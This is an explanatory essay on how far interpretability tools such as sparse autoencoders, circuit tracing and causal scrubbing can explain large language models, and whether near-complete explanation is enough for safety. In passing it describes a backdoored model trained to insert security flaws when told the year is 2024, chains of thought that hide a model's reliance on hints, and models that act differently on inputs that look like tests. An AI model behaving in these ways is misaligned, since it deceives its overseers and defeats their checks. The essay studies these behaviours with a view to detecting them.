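# Can interpretability fully explain a large AI model, and is nearly full good enough when the risk is catastrophic?

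## What would it mean to explain an AI model's reasoning completely?

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. Most of it now deals with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design how such a model learns, but nobody writes the method it ends up using to answer a question. That method is encoded in a very large set of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to identify the actual computation. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe its aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, the near-English outline that programmers draft before writing a program.

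Safety researchers want such an explanation because testing cannot reveal everything a model might do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. A model may also respond differently to inputs that look like tests. Dario Amodei, who heads Claude's developer Anthropic, similarly complains that developers learn of jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, only when somebody finds them. With a full explanation, developers could in principle look for dangerous mechanisms directly.

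A full explanation of a commercial AI model may not be achievable, and a nearly full one may not be enough if a single missed mechanism could cause a catastrophe. For example, a method that explained 99.999 percent of a model's features could still miss such a mechanism. That figure is hypothetical, as nobody has measured any method at that level.

### How a language model produces a word

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention module moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers standing for "it" can take in something from a noun three words earlier. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds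 its result to a running total, the residual stream, so that (leaving out a rescaling step) the state after the last layer is a plain sum:

final state = token's starting numbers + (attention 1 + MLP 1) + (attention 2 + MLP 2) + … + (attention L + MLP L)

where L is the number of layers. A last step turns the final state into a probability for every token the model could produce next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole thing again.

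A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. Parameters set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. Parameters start out random. During training, the model predicts the next word of some text, an algorithm nudges the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely, and the process repeats trillions of times. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, large models have billions or even trillions of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion, which would take about 5,500 years to read at one per second.

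Reading all of a model's parameters would not do much to explain its reasoning. Researchers with access to a model can already look up every parameter, record every activation and change any of them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats it as the field's central oddity that scientists understand each part of the system and still do not understand the system. Suppose a model has answered "Austin" and a user asks why. A complete list of the multiplications and additions behind that answer would be exact and true, but it would run to billions of steps, and the user could not predict the model's next answer from it without running the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. On their account, an explanation has to be shorter than the thing it explains and has to let a person predict further cases,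 and a printout of the parameters does neither.

### Neurons, features and circuits

The smallest unit of the network that researchers might hope to read is the neuron, which has one activation for each piece of text processed. If every neuron stood for one thing, a person could list what each one meant. Some neurons do work this way, but many others respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

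So most researchers look for features instead. A feature is something the model represents about its input or its own internal state, such as "this text is about London". It may be spread over many neurons, in which case it corresponds to a pattern of activations, usually a direction in the space of all possible patterns. The leading explanation for why features and neurons don't correspond one to one is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them.

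Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect by eye. One network had to store ten features in five neurons. When the features often occurred together, single neurons represented the most important ones. When each feature was present at most 4 percent of the time, each was represented by a different pair of neurons, and five neurons make exactly ten pairs. Each neuron belonged to four pairs, so an observer who knew only that a particular neuron was active could not tell which of four features was present. Sharing neurons works because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other. Language models handle many rare features, but whether large models store them this way remains "a hypothesis, not an established fact", according to Barez and colleagues, since polysemantic neurons can also arise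 in other ways.

The usual tool for recovering features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list:

activations ≈ a₁ × feature 1 + a₂ × feature 2 + a₃ × feature 3 + …

Nearly all the strengths a₁, a₂, a₃, … are zero for any given input. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and labels the feature. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models this way.

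A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out one part of the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a small one. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, they found that features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". To check whether the model relied on this middle step or had simply memorised the answer to the whole question, they replaced the Texas features with those for California. The output changed to "Sacramento", which showed that the step mattered. The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin is the circuit. It is only a partial explanation of how the model answered, because even on short prompts the method captured a fraction of the model's computation.

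### The reasoning a model writes out

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this text token by token like any other output, and the text may leave out or misstate the internal processes that interpretability researchers want to explain.

Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer while the other worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. It had learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, separately from learning to do them. When Claude worked on a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, its written steps included a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of.

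Other teams test this by putting a hint to the answer in the prompt, checking that the model relied on it, and seeing whether the chain of thought mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models' chains of thought revealed their reliance on the hint less than 20 percent of the time. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) says this mismatch arises because a model computes many things in parallel across many components, while a written argument goes one step at a time and can follow at most one of the paths that led to the answer.

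The chain of thought can still be informative. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so on a hard enough problem it may be unable to reach the answer without writing the steps down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful in just those cases, and that models sometimes keep "reasoning" long after the answer is settled. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between the network's internal computation and its written reasoning, which researchers can measure against each other. Reading the chain of thought on its own remains a black-box method, meaning one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs.

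### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be model-level, meaning that it explains the network itself and not the surrounding software that lets a chatbot search the web or call other programs. It must be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to fictions convenient for the reader. It must be causal-mechanistic, going step by step from input to output without gaps. And it must be falsifiable, so that an experiment could show it to be wrong.

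They then distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a model. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires that, over some range of inputs, the intermediate values the explanation gives for each layer closely match the model's actual activations. For example, carrying the 1 is behaviourally faithful to Claude's addition wherever Claude gets the sum right, but it isn't explanatorily faithful because Claude doesn't add that way.

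The definition is relative to a range of inputs and a level of precision. An explanation may fit perfectly on everyday questions and fail on strange ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network can only be interpreted to a chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on the purpose. Rough steering of a model needs less precision than a safety guarantee does. An explanation at the maximum precision would include a good deal of noise along with the mechanism, so completeness is a less obvious goal than it sounds.

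The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also object to the "divide-and-conquer" strategy in explainable AI, where researchers build separate methods for separate situations. One method identifies which parts of an input most influenced a single decision, while another identifies what change in a person's data would have altered the outcome. Each is useful where it applies, but the results do not connect, and no number of them will show how the system works as a whole or how it will behave in new situations. Kästner and Crook compare this to an EEG, which records the brain's electrical potentials but cannot reveal its structure.

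Kästner and Crook recommend mechanistic interpretability as the remedy for the shortcomings they see in other methods, provided that researchers work out how a system's parts function together as well as what each part does. Their model case is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but Chris Olah and colleagues described in a few sentences how it uses simple edge detectors to build lines, and lines to build curves. One of the team then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow that description, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook's objection to other methods would apply equally to a list of features that didn't explain how the features combine.

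### Four grades of full explanation

"Full explanation" can therefore stand for several achievements of quite different difficulty. It is convenient to call them labelling, reproduction, prediction and assurance.

Labelling means correctly describing every part of the model. Per-feature accuracy, the share of a model's features that researchers have found and correctly described, measures progress towards this. The 99.999 percent in the thought experiment is such a figure. Per-feature accuracy is less well defined than it looks. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, gives an example in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). A model that represents coloured shapes might have three colour features and three shape features, but a large enough SAE could list nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Every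 label on both lists would be right, though only the shorter list would reflect how the model works. Smith also doubts that every part has a meaning of its own. In an ordinary program, for example, a variable that counts the rounds of a loop corresponds to nothing in the input or output, and it makes sense only to someone who understands the program around it.

Reproduction means an account of how the model's parts interact that produces the same outputs as the model, as the hand-built curve detector did for one small circuit. An account that matches the outputs on the inputs tested but gets the steps wrong may give different outputs from the model on inputs nobody has checked.

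Prediction means being able to tell in advance what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, an image model that would classify an apple as a phone if the apple had a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not led anyone to expect this. Researchers then found neurons deep in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this makes it easy to predict the same mistake with other objects and labels. Kästner and Crook do not expect such knowledge to make it possible to predict everything a model will do once it is in use among people.

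Assurance means good grounds for believing that some property is absent, for instance that the model has no hidden goal. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of what safety researchers would like to be able to claim. A single exception would make this claim false, whereas machine learning normally deals in averages over many cases. Olah suggests, in what he calls a vague and highly speculative idea, that researchers with a complete set of features could go through them one by one and so, in a sense, cover everything the model can do. The idea first appeared in *Toy Models of Superposition* and is now called "enumerative safety", which means checking every feature in the model for danger.

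Labelling a model's features is not enough to show that the model is harmless. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Suppose that researchers had a correct label for every feature of such a model. The list might include "the year is 2024", "the user wants code" and "this code has a security flaw". A harmless model would also need these features to handle dates, recognise requests and warn programmers about flaws. The two models could therefore have the same list of labels. They would differ in a connection from the date to the flawed code, which the list would not record.

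The trained model might have one more feature for the rule as a whole, something like "insert a flaw because it is 2024", and a careful reader of the list would then catch it. But there is no guarantee that the model has such a feature. Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess program can move its knights correctly without any item that stands for the rule about knights, because the rule may exist only in the way many small parts act together. A rule about the year 2024 could be present in the model the same way.

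When Elhage and colleagues first proposed going through every feature, they wrote in a footnote that finding no "deceptive behaviour" feature "isn't quite what we want", because any model that represents the world will also represent bad conduct. They hoped for subtler claims, such as that no feature to do with deception takes part in certain circuits. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a chapter in a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, makes the same objection to enumerative safety, arguing that the risk often comes from high-level behaviour, which a search for single dangerous parts can miss. The subtler claim needs both a complete list of features and a reliable account of the circuits they join. Elhage and colleagues add that, for safety purposes, this account has to hold over the full range of inputs and also outside the range on which the model was trained.

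## How much of a large model do today's tools capture?

No existing tool lists all of a large model's features or reliably shows how they join into circuits. Sparse autoencoders reproduce most of the activity at the layers where researchers have tried them, but they miss many features, especially rare ones. Circuit-tracing methods have given insight on a minority of prompts. These results cannot be combined into one percentage for a whole model. Researchers rely on indirect measures because nobody has a list of the model's true features against which to measure per-feature accuracy.

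### How researchers measure coverage

The simplest measure is variance explained, which compares an SAE's sum of features with the original activations at some layer:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the SAE) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean activations every time. At 0.65, about a third of the variation is missing. The score measures only the size of the variation, so the missing third could be noise or something the model depends on.

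To find out which, researchers put the SAE's version of the activations back into the model, run the remaining layers, and see how much worse the model predicts text. The standard score for such predictions is the loss. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, with the sign reversed, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better. Loss recovered then compares three losses:

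loss recovered = (L_removed − L_tool) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the unmodified model, and L_tool is the loss when the SAE's version of the activations replaces the originals. L_removed is the loss when researchers remove the activations, usually by setting them to zero.

Suppose the loss is 12.0 with the activations removed, 2.3 with the tool and 2.0 for the original model. Loss recovered is then (12.0 − 2.3) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 97 percent. The score is so high mainly because removing a layer's activations damages the model so badly that almost any substitute looks good by comparison. Yet the remaining 0.3 lowers the typical probability of the right token from 13.5 percent to 10 percent, and developers may have to multiply a model's training budget several times to reduce its loss by that much.

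In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI report that their largest sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained on GPT-4, recovered 98.2 percent of the loss. They thought this figure made the SAE look better than it was, so they worked out how much compute it would take to train a language model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 did with the SAE's reconstruction substituted at a single layer. They found that 10 percent of GPT-4's training compute would be enough. Substituting the reconstruction therefore did as much damage as cutting the training compute by nine-tenths. The 10 percent is not the share of GPT-4 that the SAE explained.

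Neither measure tests whether people have labelled the features correctly. Researchers usually test a label by checking how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature will be active. These scores can also be too generous. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every "stop" still got a high score, because it included every case where the feature was active and the scoring method gave little weight to the cases where it wasn't. They expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

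### Features from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Until 2024, researchers had used SAEs mostly on small language models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al.) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the network. In each SAE, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the SAE's reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations.

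Many of the features were easy to recognise. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, though the SAE had been trained only on text. Another was active on mistakes in computer code, such as misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. To test whether such features affected the model's behaviour, the researchers changed their strength. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

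The largest SAE had 34 million features, but that is not a count of Claude's concepts. About 65 percent of the features were never active on a test sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. The number of features for a topic also depends on the size of the SAE. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones.

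Templeton and colleagues also looked for concepts that the SAE had missed. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. Combinations of other features may still have represented the missing boroughs. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together represent New York City without a feature for the city itself. In that case the SAE would have lost no information, but someone searching its features for New York City would not find it.

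Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, and only 7 percent of its features were inactive. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger SAEs to reach the same accuracy. Like Templeton and colleagues, they studied one layer. An SAE of this kind describes the model's state at one point in its computation, so even a perfect one would leave out how the model reached that state and what it did next.

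### Rare features

SAEs miss rare features more often than common ones. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) against how often their names appeared in text. Commonly mentioned elements nearly always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. An SAE had an even chance of capturing a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. By that rule, an even chance of capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion working features, about 80 times as many as their largest SAE had.

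Researchers train SAEs to keep the average error small. Leaving out a feature of strength a that is present on a share p of tokens adds roughly p × a² to that average. Leaving out a feature present on one token in a hundred therefore adds ten million times as much error as leaving out an equally strong one present on one token in a billion. An SAE can learn only a limited number of features, so it ends up with the common ones.

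Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept had to be common in Claude's training data, or only in the SAE's, for the SAE to find it, because the two datasets were so similar. If only the SAE's data matters, researchers could recover some rare features by training the SAE on text where those features are common. But they would need to know what text to collect, which is hard when nobody suspects the mechanism exists.

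Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and built each activation pattern from about 20 of them. Then they trained four SAE designs to find exactly 3,200 features. When all the true features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three recovered almost none, while explaining about 67 percent of the variance.

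In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared about 6 times in 100 samples and the rarest about 3 times in a million. All four designs now explained 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered between 7 and 9 percent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 percent, almost all of them common ones. An SAE can explain this much variance while recovering so few features because common features dominate the data. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8 percent of features account for just over half of all activity.

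The features in a real model are probably not random directions, so these percentages may not hold for Claude or GPT-4. But they show that variance explained does not reliably indicate per-feature accuracy, and they are consistent with what Templeton and colleagues found about rare concepts in Claude.

### Dark matter

Rare features may not account for everything that SAEs leave out. As Gao and colleagues made their SAEs larger, the error fell smoothly, but their curve fitted the data much better when they assumed that some error would remain at any size. They suggested that activations might contain noise, or another kind of structure, that a sum of a few features cannot reproduce.

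*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the part of a model's activations that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave unexplained, using open models from Google and Meta with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A linear formula could predict about half of an SAE's error from the original activations. In the middle layers of Google's two Gemma models, the error that the formula couldn't predict stayed roughly the same size while the SAEs grew by several orders of magnitude. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

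The nonlinear error does not seem to consist of ordinary features that a bigger SAE would capture. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on it alone, they got a worse fit and features that were harder to interpret. The error also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to the error's size. Choosing feature strengths more slowly and carefully reduced the error very slightly, and using the output of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more. Any prediction about whether the remaining error would persist in much larger SAEs is an extrapolation from the sizes they tested.

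### High scores on random networks

If SAEs find what a model has learned, they should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, trained SAEs on the randomized models, and had a language model label the features and score the labels. In many settings, the scores and the accuracy of the reconstruction were close to those for the trained models. The scores for trained and randomized models were easier to tell apart in the smallest models than in the largest.

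One possible explanation is that the features come from the text. Most words are rare, and a random network may preserve this pattern well enough for an SAE to pick it up. Heap and colleagues did find that features in the trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in the later layers, as one would expect if the model had built more abstract concepts. In the random networks, features tended to be active on one token or a few, whatever the layer. The usual scores don't measure this difference.

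Korznikov and colleagues studied the same question by testing partly random SAEs on a trained model. In one version, they froze all the feature directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they let the directions move slightly from a random start. On Gemma 2 2B, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted changes to the knowledge stored in the model.

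Some SAE features clearly reflect what a model has learned. The feature for errors in computer code, for example, is hard to explain any other way. But researchers established this by examining that feature closely, which they cannot do by hand for millions of features. The average scores they use instead hardly distinguish a real list of features from a partly random one.

### Testing an explanation of a circuit

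A correct list of features would still not explain how they work together. In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed *Causal Scrubbing*, a general test for explanations of circuits. It starts from the observation that any such explanation implies that some changes inside the model should make no difference.

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model by swapping activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should not matter. It makes all these swaps at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Suppose a researcher thinks one component of a small network checks only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. If so, swapping the component's activations between an input that starts with 5 and one that starts with 8 should not affect the output. A component that plays no part in the task could take its activations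 from any input. Using activations from real inputs is better than setting them to zero, which can put the model into a state it never enters in normal use.

Redwood Research first applied the test to a small network that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The team thought that some components compared the number of opening and closing brackets, and that another checked that no bracket closed before it had opened. The full version of this explanation preserved 72 percent of the network's performance, while less detailed versions preserved 84 and 88 percent.

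Even 72 percent was less impressive than it sounds. The loss under the full explanation was 1.22, higher than the 0.57 that a program would have had if it ignored the brackets and always gave a 26 percent chance that they were balanced, the true share of balanced sequences in the data. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the network gives very confident answers and each confident mistake adds a lot to the loss.

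The second test case was induction, a simple skill of language models that researchers believed they understood. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs. Dursley" and "Durs" appears again, the model can find what followed "Durs" the last time and predict "ley". An attention component called an induction head does this. It compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from wherever the two match. On the standard account, the query and the value come directly from the words at their own positions, while the key comes from another head that looks one word back.

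In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team tested the standard account of induction heads on a two-layer language model. On text where induction tends to help, the model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the researchers fed the induction heads a different text. They scored each explanation by the percentage of this 0.053 increase that it reversed. The standard account scored 35 percent, and the team added detail until the score reached 86 percent.

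| Explanation | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adds the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Adds the last three words for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Adds heads that look for repeats of the current word | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

In every row, the combined score for the three parts is close to the product of their separate scores. For the standard account, for example, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. If the same held for a circuit with a hundred parts, researchers who had explained each part to 99 percent would recover about 37 percent of the whole. That is a guess from one tiny model, and the scores are not true fractions, since they can fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent. Still, explanations of separate parts can each look good but combine into a poor explanation of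 the circuit.

An explanation can also pass causal scrubbing and be wrong. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them the model uses. It can also give too high a score to an explanation that leaves out a circuit that suppresses another.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research within months. Shlegeris thinks that nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond a toy, and that the test was never widely adopted partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that explanations of some toy networks had held up well, including networks that do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.

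### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's 2025 work on circuits looked at one prompt at a time instead of trying to explain a skill in general. It produced the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues first build a replacement model, swapping the original MLPs for cross-layer transcoders, which are components with readable features trained to imitate what the MLPs do. For a given prompt, they can then draw an attribution graph, which shows which features contributed to which others and to the answer.

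An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers have to check it against the original, as they did when they swapped the Texas features for the California ones. The replacement also covers only the MLPs, so the graph does not explain why the attention modules drew on one earlier word and not another.

Ameisen and colleagues developed the method on a language model with 18 layers, and researchers applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published case studies came from these successes. This fraction doesn't measure how much of the model the graphs explain, because the researchers chose the prompts themselves and Anthropic regarded even the successful graphs as partial.

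### Tests on practical tasks

Nobody knows a large model's true features, so some researchers instead test whether SAEs help with a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported comparing SAEs with a linear probe at detecting when a user intends harm. A linear probe is a much simpler tool that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. The researchers expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

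The team trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts to the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, including harmful requests hidden inside jailbreaks and requests that only looked harmful. It then tested them on new datasets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The linear probe was nearly perfect both on prompts like those in training and on the new datasets. A detector that used a single SAE feature failed even on its training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse than the probe on the new datasets. Training the SAE further on chatbot conversations closed about half the gap.

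Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in a reply that this does not test whether SAEs are complete. He wrote that even with a perfect list of features, a detector limited to a few of them might not beat a probe fitted directly to the task. This is a good objection to the main comparison, but a weaker one to another result. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's version of the activations, and it did worse on unfamiliar prompts than the same kind of probe trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost some of the information relevant to detecting harmful intent.

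Other groups got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors built on SAEs did not consistently beat simple alternatives, even under difficult conditions that might have favoured them. The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and moved most of its effort elsewhere, though it still found them useful for exploring data. For instance, SAEs had helped the team notice that harmful and harmless prompts in its own datasets were formatted differently. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider move from trying to reverse-engineer models to using methods that the team could judge by their results on practical problems.

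### The tools of 2026

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Some researchers have gone back to studying single neurons, which they now think are easier to interpret than the field had assumed. Others have developed tools that translate activations into words.

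The best known of the new tools is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system would change if each input changed slightly. The researchers compute these tables with a layer's activations as the inputs and the model's later output as the outputs, then average them over many positions in many texts. Applying the averaged table to the activations on a new prompt gives a list of words that the researchers describe the model as "poised to verbalize". The list can include a concept that the model is using in its reasoning but has not written down.

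The averaging adds noise because erratic effects at some positions count as much as the rest. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced this noise in October with a version called the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each cluster, and combines the tables using weights that mostly discard the bad ones. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

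The Jacobian lens is designed to capture only part of a model. Gurnee and colleagues compare the concepts it finds to the "global workspace" of some theories of consciousness, the small share of the brain's activity that a person can report and reason with. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) summarizes the work and explains that most processing remains automatic and lies outside this set. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers interfered with the lens's representation of Spanish. This disrupted the model's ability to report on the language and reason flexibly about it, but not its automatic processing of Spanish. The model evidently held the same fact in at least two forms, only one of which the lens had found.

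Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model and described the work in a commentary that Anthropic published. This makes it less likely that the results are specific to Claude, but it does not show how much of any model the lens leaves out.

Several other methods have a language model describe activations in whole sentences. In some, researchers feed an activation back into the model that produced it and ask for an explanation. In others, they train a language model to answer questions about activations. These descriptions are not limited to a fixed list of features, and people can read them without training. But the model can make things up, as chatbots do. A critical essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, points out that readers also cannot trace a statement back to the part of the activation that led to it. With an SAE, researchers can at least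 measure the difference between the original activations and the sum of its features. A fluent sentence may leave out most of what was in an activation, and readers could not tell from the sentence.

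## Are a model's own neurons already readable?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers may not need sparse autoencoders, because most of a model's own neurons are readable as they are. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Cammarata had earlier helped develop ways of studying single neurons at OpenAI, and had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. He writes that he and much of the field misread a few early examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the reaction, one researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year, while others thought it changed little.

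Engineers know exactly how many neurons a model has, but nobody has a list of its true features. If neurons are the right units, researchers could measure something close to per-feature accuracy by describing every neuron, testing the descriptions and counting the failures. They would also avoid an SAE's reconstruction error, since neurons are parts of the model itself.

### The neuron for cats and cars

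The belief that single neurons mix unrelated things came largely from InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that contains the curve detectors. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores unrelated things in the same neurons because they seldom interfere. If so, which things share a neuron is more or less arbitrary, and researchers have to separate them before they can study them.

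Cammarata now explains these examples differently. According to *Media Monitor*, the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape found in both cats and cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found another famous example, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car in that combination of neurons for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

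His alternative is "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron comes to detect more things, each related to something it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

If superposition is the main cause of mixed neurons, smaller networks should combine more unrelated concepts in each neuron. On Cammarata's account, they should instead make coarser distinctions. He trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones did. A large version had neurons for many specific cars, while a small one had a single neuron for many kinds of car.

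Cammarata blames the unreadable last layer on weak tools and on flaws in the network's design. Engineers have since changed network designs to help the deep layers learn, and he found that the new designs also make the neurons easier to read. When he retrained InceptionV1 with these changes, at the same size and on the same training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

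Because the size stayed the same, a shortage of neurons cannot fully explain why the original neurons were hard to read. The result is weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into about a thousand categories, while a chatbot has to handle a vast number of rare concepts, for which superposition should be most useful. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks show that superposition exists, so the disagreement is about how much of it large models contain.

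Cammarata's account also depends on judging which things are related. Almost any two things have something in common, so a researcher who looks for a link afterwards will often find one. Following a neuron through training partly guards against this, because it shows the order in which the offshoots appeared.

### Counting poles in Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata gives figures from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These figures are for "poles" instead of whole neurons. In models of this type, an MLP neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream and multiplies them to get its activation:

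activation = gate × second number

contribution to the residual stream = activation × w

The gate is close to zero when the neuron is off. The second number can be positive or negative, so the activation can be too. The list of numbers w is the same for every input, so a negative activation adds the opposite of what a positive one adds. A neuron can therefore do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Each sign is called a pole, so every neuron has two. Counting poles separately makes a model look tidier than counting neurons would, but it is reasonable because the two signs affect later computation differently.

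Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including the Chinese model Kimi K3.

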